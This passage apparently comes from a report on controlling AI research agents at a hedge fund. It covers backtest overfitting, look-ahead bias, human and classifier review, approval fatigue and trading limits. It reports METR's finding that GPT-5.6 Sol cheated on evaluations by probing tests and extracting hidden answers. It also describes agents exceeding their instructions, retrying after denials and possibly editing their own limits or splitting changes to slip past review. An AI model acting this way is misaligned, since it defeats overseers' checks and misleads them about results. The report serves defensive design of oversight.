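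A fund that wants to test more than one signal can set a query budget, such as 20 tests a year. The budget has to cover the whole firm, because an agent could otherwise ask a second agent to submit its signals. The passing threshold also has to rise with the number of tests allowed. With two years of data, a single test needs a threshold Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 to keep the chance of passing a worthless signal at 5%. Twenty tests need a threshold of about 2.0 to keep the combined chance at 5%. A signal with a true ratio of 1 would pass the first threshold 41% of the time and the second only 8%. The fund can improve these odds by holding out more years of data, but then the agent has fewer to learn from. Waiting for live results also takes years.

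*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, for answering more questions with the same holdout. It compares a result on the research data with the result on the holdout. Suppose a signal's Rank IC is 0.05 on the research data and the threshold is 0.02. If the holdout gives 0.045, Thresholdout returns 0.05, and the agent learns only that the two figures are close. If the holdout gives 0.01, Thresholdout returns 0.01 plus some random noise and deducts one query from the query budget. The threshold is also noisy, so the agent can't find the exact holdout value by making small changes. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

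The agent therefore uses up its budget mainly on queries that reveal overfitting. But the method suits large samples better than market history. Its privacy guarantee, which limits how much the answers can reveal about any one observation, gets stronger as 2B/(σn) gets smaller, where B is the budget, σ the amount of noise and n the number of observations. With the same noise and protection, 500 trading days support only one-hundredth of the budget that a survey of 50,000 people would. Adding stocks helps less than it seems to, because they tend to move together. The proof also assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that stays the same, but markets change and one turbulent day often follows another. A fund could use the method to screen candidates, but it should keep data from a separate period sealed for the final test.

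### Information from the future

A signal can also pass a sealed test through look-ahead bias, which means using information that nobody had at the time. A single timestamp can cause it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock after headlines about good earnings and bets against it after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used the publication time and traded at the next open, it lost 0.067%. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, because the first version treated a 16:05 headline as if a trader could have used it at 16:00.

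The choice of stocks can also bring future information into a test. Wang's 56 companies are large today, and in 2020 an equal investment in each returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund. Part of that difference comes from knowing in advance which companies would stay large.

Point-in-time data prevents these errors by recording when each value became available. The lakehouse catalog keeps old versions of card_spend, so a backtest for a Monday can use the figures the fund had on that Monday, before the vendor corrected them. This works only from the day the fund began to store the table. The vendor may have revised earlier history before delivering it, so a person has to ask the vendor whether it did.

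A program can check for remaining leaks. Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which random values replace all prices and headlines after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay identical. The check caught all 48 leaks that he planted, but only when he chose days on which the agent made decisions. With fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The example fund could apply the check to the signal's code by confirming that scores for past days don't change when later data is replaced.

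Even correctly dated news may be useless by the time the fund can trade. In the sealed test by Dehkordi and colleagues, three commercial models read the news at 09:15. Their forecasts correlated at 0.074 to 0.077 with the price move from the previous close to the open, and at about zero with the move after the open. A backtest that starts from the previous close would include gains that a buyer at the open could not have earned.

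### What the model remembers

A language model's training text includes market history, so the model may have learned what is in prices_holdout without reading the table. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

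Some backtest prompts, including the baseline prompt in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), instruct the model not to use information about events after the test date. A firm has no direct way to confirm that the model complied. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Dehkordi and colleagues hid company names, people and dates in their news items, then asked each model to pick the company from four in the same sector. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. Recognizing the company doesn't always improve the forecast, though. Showing one of these models the real names raised the correlation between its forecasts and returns only from 0.026 to 0.029.

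How much a model's memory of its training data matters depends on what the agent produces. If a model reads the news every morning and picks stocks, its memory can affect each decision in the backtest. The restaurant signal is a fixed formula, so memory can only affect which formula the agent proposes. That is still a problem if the agent suggests delivery chains because its training data covered their performance in 2020.

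The cleanest test uses dates after the model's training cutoff, because its training data can't include those prices, but this may leave only a few months. Each time the fund moves to a newer model, less of prices_holdout falls after the cutoff. The fund should therefore record the training cutoff of every model that contributed to a signal and run the final test only on dates after the latest cutoff.

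Wang also tested whether agents can pick stocks. Six small to mid-size models made 91 runs through a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020. No run earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common styles, such as growth stocks, would explain. In the median run, those exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. These agents traded directly and didn't write signals, so the result is weak evidence about the restaurant formula. Comparing a signal's return with its exposures is still useful, because a signal that mostly selects growth stocks can look skillful in a year when growth stocks rise.

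### Exploiting the scorer

An agent rewarded for a high backtest score may find ways to raise the score without improving the signal. The research organization METR (2026) found similar behavior in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

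| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of the figures robust. Its tasks involved software, so the results don't indicate how often a research agent would cheat in a backtest, but they show how much one counting decision can change a measurement. The example fund should decide in advance to count an exploited backtest as both a failure and a trial, so that the agent can't improve its record by having bad runs thrown out.

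The agent's code might print holdout prices in an error message or overwrite the file where the test program saves its result. To prevent this, the fund can run the agent's code in one process, accept only a table of stock scores from it, and calculate the returns in another process that the code can't reach. The agent should receive a fixed set of numbers and no error text that contains data.

Other exploits break no rule. If the simulation fills every order at the closing price, whatever its size, a long search will drift toward tiny companies whose shares the fund could never buy in quantity. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores well. The firm can check for faults in the simulator by running the whole process on many sets of shuffled prices. If a signal regularly makes money on them, the simulator has a fault. The firm could also run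 finalists through a second backtest program, which is less likely to have the same fault. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) also warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio from another program.

### Automatic tests and economic rationale

Software can do much of this work once the fund has set the rules, but each check still depends on a decision the fund must make itself.

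| Check | What a program can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Count runs, group similar ones and calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio | How similar two signals must be to count as one trial |
| Look-ahead | Change future data and compare the scores | Whether the vendor's dates show when clients received the data |
| Holdout | Run the signal once and apply the bar | How many good signals the fund is willing to reject |
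| Simulator | Test on shuffled prices and in a second program | Whether the fund could have made the simulated trades |
| Hypothesis | Store a dated hash of it before the first backtest | Whether the explanation makes economic sense |

The economic rationale matters because a statistical test doesn't measure how likely a signal is to be genuine. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing a test's result with that probability as one of five common errors. Suppose a test passes half of all genuine signals and 5% of worthless ones. If one idea in 100 is genuine, only about 9% of the signals that pass will be genuine. If the fund tests only ideas with a convincing reason behind them, and one in five of those is genuine, the figure rises to 71%.

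For the restaurant signal, a reviewer could ask why other investors, who can buy the same card data, haven't already pushed up the price. A good answer might be that the vendor has few clients or that the chains are too small for large funds. Such an answer is weaker if it comes after the backtest. Bailey and colleagues complained in 2014 that researchers invented explanations afterwards to justify chance patterns. Man Group's rule that the hypothesis must come before the code guards against this, and the dated hash would let the example fund enforce the order. Neither safeguard helps if the agent writes 1,000 plausible hypotheses in advance, so each hypothesis also has to count as a trial.

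## Human review: what it catches and how checkpoints are built

Even after a statistical test, most of the signals that reach a reviewer may be worthless, because bad ideas greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose the example fund's agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are real. If the test passes 80% of the real ideas and 5% of the false ones, about 58 signals reach the release gate, and only 8 (14%) are real.

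A reviewer who keeps 90% of the real signals and rejects 80% of the false ones approves about 17, of which about seven are real. Review has raised the share of real signals from 14% to 42%, but more than half of the signals that receive money are still worthless. The size of the improvement depends on one ratio:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of real signals kept ÷ share of false signals kept)

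In this case the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. If a reviewer approves 90% of good and bad signals alike, the ratio is 1 and the review adds nothing. A reviewer at the release gate therefore makes it safer only if they reject bad signals much more often than good ones.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

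Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Many faults in a signal are of this kind. If a backtest uses first-quarter sales in April, every number may be correct, but the reviewer has to realize that the sales figure wasn't known yet.

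The participants were online workers who spent about a minute on each table, so a professional with more time should do better. Beck and colleagues also told everyone that the figures came from an AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the same errors people would miss in a colleague's work.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had graded it, and others that an AI had. When the fair grade was 8, the grades from teachers who saw the AI label were 22% further from it than those from teachers who saw the colleague label. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no clear difference. The effect is modest, since the 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points and the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points. The result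 suggests reviewers might too readily accept an evaluator agent's decision to discard a good signal.

Experiments with programmers give less reason to blame the AI label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed short programs, most of which contained planted bugs. The code author's job title influenced their ratings, but a note that the author had used AI did not. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, 32 software engineers gave code labeled as AI-written similar scrutiny to other code but spent longer on it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 385 developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, whether the label named a person or an AI.

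People can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no average improvement, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Contextual information that the AI lacked did help. A reviewer at the fund might similarly know that a restaurant chain has just changed its payment provider, which would distort its card receipts.

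### Approval rates and fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. Suppose a user approves 930 of 1,000 requests. If the 70 refused requests were the only dangerous ones, the user made no mistakes. But if only ten requests were dangerous and the user approved all ten, the approval rate would be the same and every dangerous command would have run. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

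In a test by Anthropic, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of the decline may be because the testers who got through many requests were the fastest clickers.

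Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Their catch rate is weak evidence of how well an analyst who spends hours on one signal would do, but it shows that a high approval rate can hide a very low detection rate. This table applies several levels of accuracy to the 58 signals at the release gate, with the testers' catch rate in the last row.

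| Reviewer | Real signals approved | False signals approved | Share of approved signals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Keeps 90% of real, rejects 95% of false | 7.2 | 2.5 | 74% |
| Keeps 90% of real, rejects 80% of false | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| Keeps 93% of real, rejects 50% of false | 7.4 | 24.8 | 23% |
| Keeps 97% of real, rejects 14% of false | 7.8 | 42.6 | 15% |

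The tired reviewer in the last row approves about 50 of the 58 signals. An approval rate is informative when the fund has an estimate of how many signals are real. If only about eight are real, at least 42 of those approvals are wrong.

At four hours per signal, careful review of 58 signals takes about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks for one person. An agent that produces ten times as many ideas would need ten reviewers to finish in the same time. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck for agents that work on data branches. Programmers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) make the same complaint about code. They describe the same number of reviewers handling far more code, and approving it faster when it looks professional.

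Overloaded people may stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts.

The fund could reduce the reviewer's load with a stricter screen. If the screen passed 60% of real signals and 1% of false ones, only 16 signals would reach the reviewer, who would need 64 hours to check them. With the reviewer who rejects 80% of false signals, 73% of the approved signals would be real. The fund would approve five real signals instead of seven and two worthless ones instead of ten, which may be a reasonable trade-off.

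### A checkpoint for the restaurant signal

A single checkpoint at the end catches errors late. CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026) reports a panel's warning that an agent's errors can spread through a chain of decisions before any person looks. The fund can add a short review of the hypothesis before the agent writes code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People therefore seem more willing to object to a plan than to one of its steps.

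At the release gate, the review form first shows the researcher's original request, the hypothesis and the date each input became public, but not the backtest result. The reviewer writes down whether the idea makes sense and what would make it fail, and only then sees how the signal performed. The result comes last because Goulas and colleagues found that a suggested grade strongly influenced the grade teachers gave.

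Next, the form shows the exact release, the number of trials, the result on prices_holdout and the effect on the portfolio. For example, it might show that the signal would put $20 million into 14 restaurant shares, nine of which the firm already holds through another live signal. The reviewer could work this out from the logs, but may not have the time or think to look.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of summary with 80 participants, each using one of four interfaces. Participants decided whether an agent could take actions such as sending a file. In one case, the recipient was allowed but the file contained data that the user had said must not leave.

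| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the single statement could be due to chance, and people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Summaries also have to be correct. The monitoring program built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so the fund should link every statement to the underlying records and mark missing evidence as missing. If nobody knows whether the vendor revised its card data, the fund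 should note that on the form and block approval until someone finds out.

The reviewer then calculates one company's score for one past date from the original rows. This takes perhaps half an hour and forces the reviewer to think about what each number means. Both approval and rejection should require a written reason. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants flagged fewer errors if they had to supply the correct value for each one, so a form that demands extra work only for rejection would encourage approval.

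The researcher who directs the agent may not review its signal. Anyone whose bonus depends on the signal, or who reports to someone whose bonus does, is also excluded. The form hides the researcher's name because seniority influenced ratings in the code-review experiment. Hiding the name will not always work at a small fund, where people know which researcher studies restaurants.

Any new release ID needs fresh approval, and so do some changes that leave the ID the same.

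| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes how it collects card purchases | Yes | The column has the same name but measures something different |
| The fund raises the signal's capital limit | Yes | Larger trades cost more, and the original test may not cover them |
| Another signal starts buying the same shares | Yes, for the combined position | The reviewer judged the risk of one signal alone |
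| New daily rows arrive and pass their checks | No | The reviewer expected them |
| The fund lowers the capital limit | No | Less money is at risk |

If the reviewer doesn't respond within two working days, the request goes to a second reviewer. After five days it expires, and the last approved version keeps running. Silence should never count as approval, because everything in the queue would then be released when reviewers were too busy to respond. A person on duty can still reduce a position immediately. Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic mode similarly stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if it is running where it can't ask anyone.

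A rejection has to cover the idea as well as the release. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents look for another route after a denial. The example fund's agent might change one parameter of the restaurant signal and resubmit it. The fund should send the new version to the same reviewer, with the earlier rejection attached, so the agent can't keep trying until it finds a more lenient reviewer.

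### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The fund can measure its reviewers by planting signals with known faults in their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. One signal might use sales figures before their publication date, and another might copy a live signal under a new name. Some faults should be conceptual, since people in the emissions experiment usually missed that kind. The merge program keeps a list of the planted release IDs and rejects them, so a planted signal can't reach live trading even if a reviewer approves it.

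The fund also needs to plant some good signals, such as old ones with a long live record. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy well takes many planted faults. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 100 planted faults and the same catch rate, the interval is about 71% to 87%. At four hours each, 100 reviews would take one reviewer ten working weeks, so the fund would have to pool results across reviewers or accept a rough estimate. It should also record when each review took place, since a catch rate that falls late in the day would suggest fatigue.

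Planted errors measure reviewers' attention but may not improve it. Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong figures at the start, which did not make them more accurate afterwards. A bonus for the best performers didn't help either. An explicit warning may be more useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which warning non-experts that an AI made errors reduced the bias they picked up from it.

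### Risk tiers and a second model

Supporters of lighter review could reply that these figures describe people who review too much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. The second nominally has more oversight but may catch fewer harmful requests, because the reviewer is tired by the time one arrives. The comparison is based on modeling, not on observations of reviewers.

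Under this approach, the fund would relax its rule that a person signs every release ID and divide changes into tiers.

| Tier | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Draft code in the agent's scratch space | Automatic checks |
| Middle | A new setting that moves less than $1 million | Automatic checks and a second model, with a person examining one change in ten afterwards |
| High | A new signal, a new data source or a higher capital limit | A person, after the automatic checks and the second model |

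Research on radiologists gives this some support. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to use AI predictions better, cases should usually go to a person alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

A second model can also do well at a narrow task. The automatic mode in Claude Code uses a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, compared with 13.6% for people. But Anthropic reported in March that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes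 changes to production systems.

The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it, so its results don't show that a model can recognize a false signal. If a model could screen signals as well as the reviewer who rejects 80% of false ones, it would cut the queue from 58 signals to 17, and human review would take 68 hours instead of 230. If the human reviewer then rejected 80% of the remaining false signals, 77% of the approved signals would be real.

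Sending people fewer cases doesn't guarantee that they will judge them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as adding travel insurance that nobody had requested. One group reviewed every action and approved 40.3% of these seven. For another group, a model handled routine actions and passed on ten, including all seven, but people still approved 46.1% of the seven. The sessions were too short to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reviewing fewer actions over a working week.

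### Errors that both reviewers miss

The 77% figure assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes. If the model removes the obvious faults, the signals that remain will be harder to judge. If the person catches only 30% of the false signals that the model missed, the share of real signals rises to 48%, little better than the 42% from a single good review.

Anthropic's command test offers some evidence of this overlap. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the testers', the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only six.

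Two models may share even more of their mistakes. Sury cites research by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira, which found that trading agents built on similar models react alike to similar market signals. The finding is about trading, but the same mechanism could affect review. If the agent proposes delivery chains because its training data described their success in 2020, a reviewing model trained on the same articles will probably accept the idea.

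The fund can use a reviewing model from a different company than the agent's, though the two models' training data may still overlap. It can also withhold the agent's arguments from the reviewing model. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier sees an action, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Including those messages and the results of tool calls worsened the classifier's performance on cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. A model reviewing a signal needs the hypothesis, but not the arguments the agent made for it after the backtest.

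Planting errors can show how often the two reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about four of the same errors. If they both miss the same 12, the second review is much less useful than would be expected from that reviewer's score alone.

### Small changes that add up

Tiers can also miss a large change made through a series of small edits that each stay under the limit. The verifier for card_spend, described earlier, rejects any edit that changes total spending by more than 1%. If the agent deletes 0.5% of the purchases as duplicates every day, each edit passes, but after ten days the table has lost almost 5% of its spending. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid review.

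The same gap exists for capital. The agent could propose 12 settings for 12 different signals, each moving $900,000 into the same restaurant chain. Each change is below the $1 million limit, but together they create a $10.8 million position that no person has approved.

Parkinson and colleagues observe that approval systems rarely account for how much access an agent already has or how often it has asked. They propose an access budget that repeated requests use up faster. The fund could set a similar budget for changes by adding up the effects of all its agents on each table and each company. If it counted each agent separately, one agent could continue where another had reached its limit.

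If the 1% allowance for card_spend renewed every month, the agent could remove about 11% of the spending in a year. The fund should instead measure the total change from the last version that a person approved. In the example of daily deletions, the third edit would go to a reviewer. Legitimate corrections also use up the allowance, so the table's owner would have to approve a new baseline from time to time, after looking at all the changes since the last one.

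## Limits on money: staged capital, pre-trade controls and shut-off

A fund could let every signal that passes the automatic tests trade a small sum without review, and rely on limits the agent can't change to cap the loss. If the example fund gave each of the 58 signals at its release gate $1 million and shut off any signal that lost $100,000, it could lose at most $5.8 million, or 0.58% of its capital, as long as every stop worked. The fund would also save about 230 hours of review.

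This argument is strong because the cap doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the signal. But the cap limits only trading losses, and a trade based on deal_files may be insider dealing however small it is.

### From paper trading to full allocation

The fund can raise a signal's capital in stages. In paper trading, the signal runs on live prices but sends no orders. In a pilot, it trades a small amount of real money.

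| Stage | Capital | What the fund can learn | Who can move the signal up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading, three months | None | Whether the code runs every morning and gives the expected scores | The merge program, if every check passes |
| Pilot, six to 12 months | $1 million | What the trades really cost | An independent reviewer and the head of risk, together |
| Full allocation | Up to $20 million | How costs grow with size and, slowly, whether the signal has skill | Nobody, without a fresh approval |

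This relaxes the fund's rule that a person signs every release ID, but only for pilots. Neither the agent nor the researcher who directs it can move a signal up a stage. Moving one down should be easy, so a program can do it automatically and the person on duty can do it at any time.

Paper trading can't replace the pilot, because a simulator has to guess what price the fund would have paid.

### What a pilot can lose and what it can prove

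A pilot of 0.1% of the $1 billion fund is $1 million. A stop at 10% limits the loss to about $100,000 if the fund can close the positions at that point, but prices can jump past a stop. If the pilot has all its money in shares of 14 restaurant companies and a food-safety scare makes them all open 25% lower, it loses $250,000 before it can sell anything. The size of the pilot is a firmer limit, because a pilot that only buys shares, without borrowed money, can't lose more than its $1 million. Short selling removes that guarantee, because a share that the fund has bet against can more than double in price.

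Proving skill takes much longer than limiting losses. Researchers often look for a t-statistic of at least 2, which a worthless signal exceeds only about 2% of the time. For a signal's returns:

expected t-statistic ≈ true yearly Sharpe ratio × √(years of trading)

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Chance of exceeding 2 after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 2% |
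| 0.5 | 16 | 7% |
| 1 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |

Even after four years, a signal with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of exceeding 2.

Surviving the stop is also weak evidence that a signal is real. If returns typically vary by 10% a year, a worthless signal has roughly a 32% chance of hitting a 10% stop in its first year, before trading costs, and a signal with a true ratio of 1 has a 9% chance. Of the 58 signals, about 34 worthless ones and seven real ones would therefore survive the year. The share of real signals would rise from 14% to 18%, whereas the reviewer who rejects 80% of false signals raised it to 42%.

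A fund that picks the pilots with the highest returns may still pick worthless ones, because the best of 50 worthless pilots can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3 after one year. The fund should count every pilot as a trial and review a signal properly before giving it more money. Loss limits can reasonably replace individual review at the start of a pilot, but not when the fund is about to raise a signal's capital from $1 million to $20 million.

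A pilot measures trading costs quickly, because every trade provides a comparison of the simulated price with the real one. If the difference typically varies by 0.5%, 400 trades give its average to within about 0.05 percentage points. But costs measured in a pilot with $1 million understate the costs of trading with $20 million. By a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order 20 times as large moves the price about 4.5 times as far. This is a reason to raise the capital limit in steps.

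### Live tests of language-model trading

The startup Nof1 ran a public contest called Alpha Arena in October and November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models received live and past prices, trading volumes and selected technical indicators. Each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks under the same prompts, as Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives these results:

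| Model | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost $16,829, or 28% of their capital. The news site ForkLog reports a larger loss for Claude, $4,201, but Protos and Benzinga both report the smaller figure. Nof1 said trading costs dominated the early results because the agents traded too often and fees wiped out their small gains. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude only 38.

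Qwen's 22% gain in Alpha Arena is weak evidence of skill. If a cryptocurrency account typically varies by 100% a year, it varies by about 20% in two weeks, and the best of six unskilled, independent traders can be expected to gain about 25% before costs. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* also found Qwen the most profitable of the agents it tested in live currency markets, but that is a different market, so the result doesn't confirm that the Alpha Arena gain was due to skill.

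In a later Alpha Arena round, the winner returned 12%, according to ForkLog, but by December 8 only one model, Grok 4.2, was still profitable. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), such contests mostly lose money and tend to be short, and many organizers use them to launch other products. The investment firms provide little evidence, since Poesis's autonomous run lasted a week and Lumenai has published no results.

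These models chose trades directly, so their losses are weak evidence about how a tested signal would perform, but they do illustrate the value of a stop. A 10% stop that worked perfectly would have cut the four losing models' combined loss from $19,550 to about $4,000, though it might also have shut off a model that dipped before finishing with a profit.

### Limits on positions and orders

A stop reacts only after the fund has lost money. Pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm, and the example fund could set these for the restaurant pilot:

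| Limit | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $100,000 in any one company | One bad forecast that uses up the account |
| Concentration | $30 million in restaurant shares across all signals | Many signals that make the same bet |
| Turnover | $100,000 of trades a day | Steady losses to trading costs |
| Order value | $25,000 per order | A wrong quantity |
| Order price | Within 2% of the last trade | A purchase at an absurd price |
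| Repetition | 50 orders a day, after which a person must restart the signal | A program stuck in a loop |

The turnover limit restricts trading costs, which can build up for a long time before they trigger the stop. Trading $100,000 a day at a cost of 0.2% per trade would cost the pilot about $50,000 a year, or 5% of its capital. At that rate, trading costs alone would take two years to trigger a 10% stop.

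The program that checks the limits must count orders that haven't executed yet. If the pilot holds $60,000 of one chain and sends five $20,000 orders, each one passes when checked against the current holding alone, but the pilot will own $160,000 if all five execute.

The agent must not be able to edit any of these settings. A larger position earns more whenever the forecast is right, so an agent searching for higher returns could find that raising the limit works better than improving the signal. The agent must not control the program's inputs either. If it could record a $100 share as costing $10, the program would let the pilot hold ten times as many shares. The head of risk should control the settings, and the program should take prices and positions from sources that the agent can't change.

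A separate account with no borrowing is another safeguard. The trading platform Robinhood keeps portfolios managed by AI agents in dedicated accounts and notifies customers of every trade, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, lost more than $460 million from orders its software sent in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The error came from ordinary code and involved no AI agent or bad forecast.

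Knight had installed new code on its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated the old code. The old code had stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares and never retested the old code. When 212 customer orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending orders to exchanges after those customer orders had been filled.

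Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving the firm with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of short sales. Knight's position limits didn't count orders that hadn't executed yet. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

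Knight relied on staff to notice problems. Its monitoring tool showed positions without the limits that applied to them, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Then engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old code there too.

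An automatic position limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately, whereas a loss limit would have reacted only after the positions existed and prices had moved. A release ID would have helped even earlier, because the eighth server would have failed the check if each server had calculated its ID before trading, as the example fund's production program does. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The trading loss was about 38 times that penalty.

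### Whom the US and EU rules bind

The SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give customers such access. The rule doesn't bind a fund that trades through a broker.

The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It binds investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading and firms that give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the rules also cover some venue members that don't need a license as investment firms. If a client with direct access isn't an EU investment firm, the access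 provider alone is responsible for compliance. The example fund could therefore rely on its broker's controls to meet RTS 6 when it buys shares in Paris.

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Required limits | Credit or capital thresholds, and blocks on orders with a wrong price or size or that look like duplicates | Limits on order price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions, as well as market and credit risk |
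| Who controls them | The broker-dealer, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks | For a client with direct access, only the access provider |
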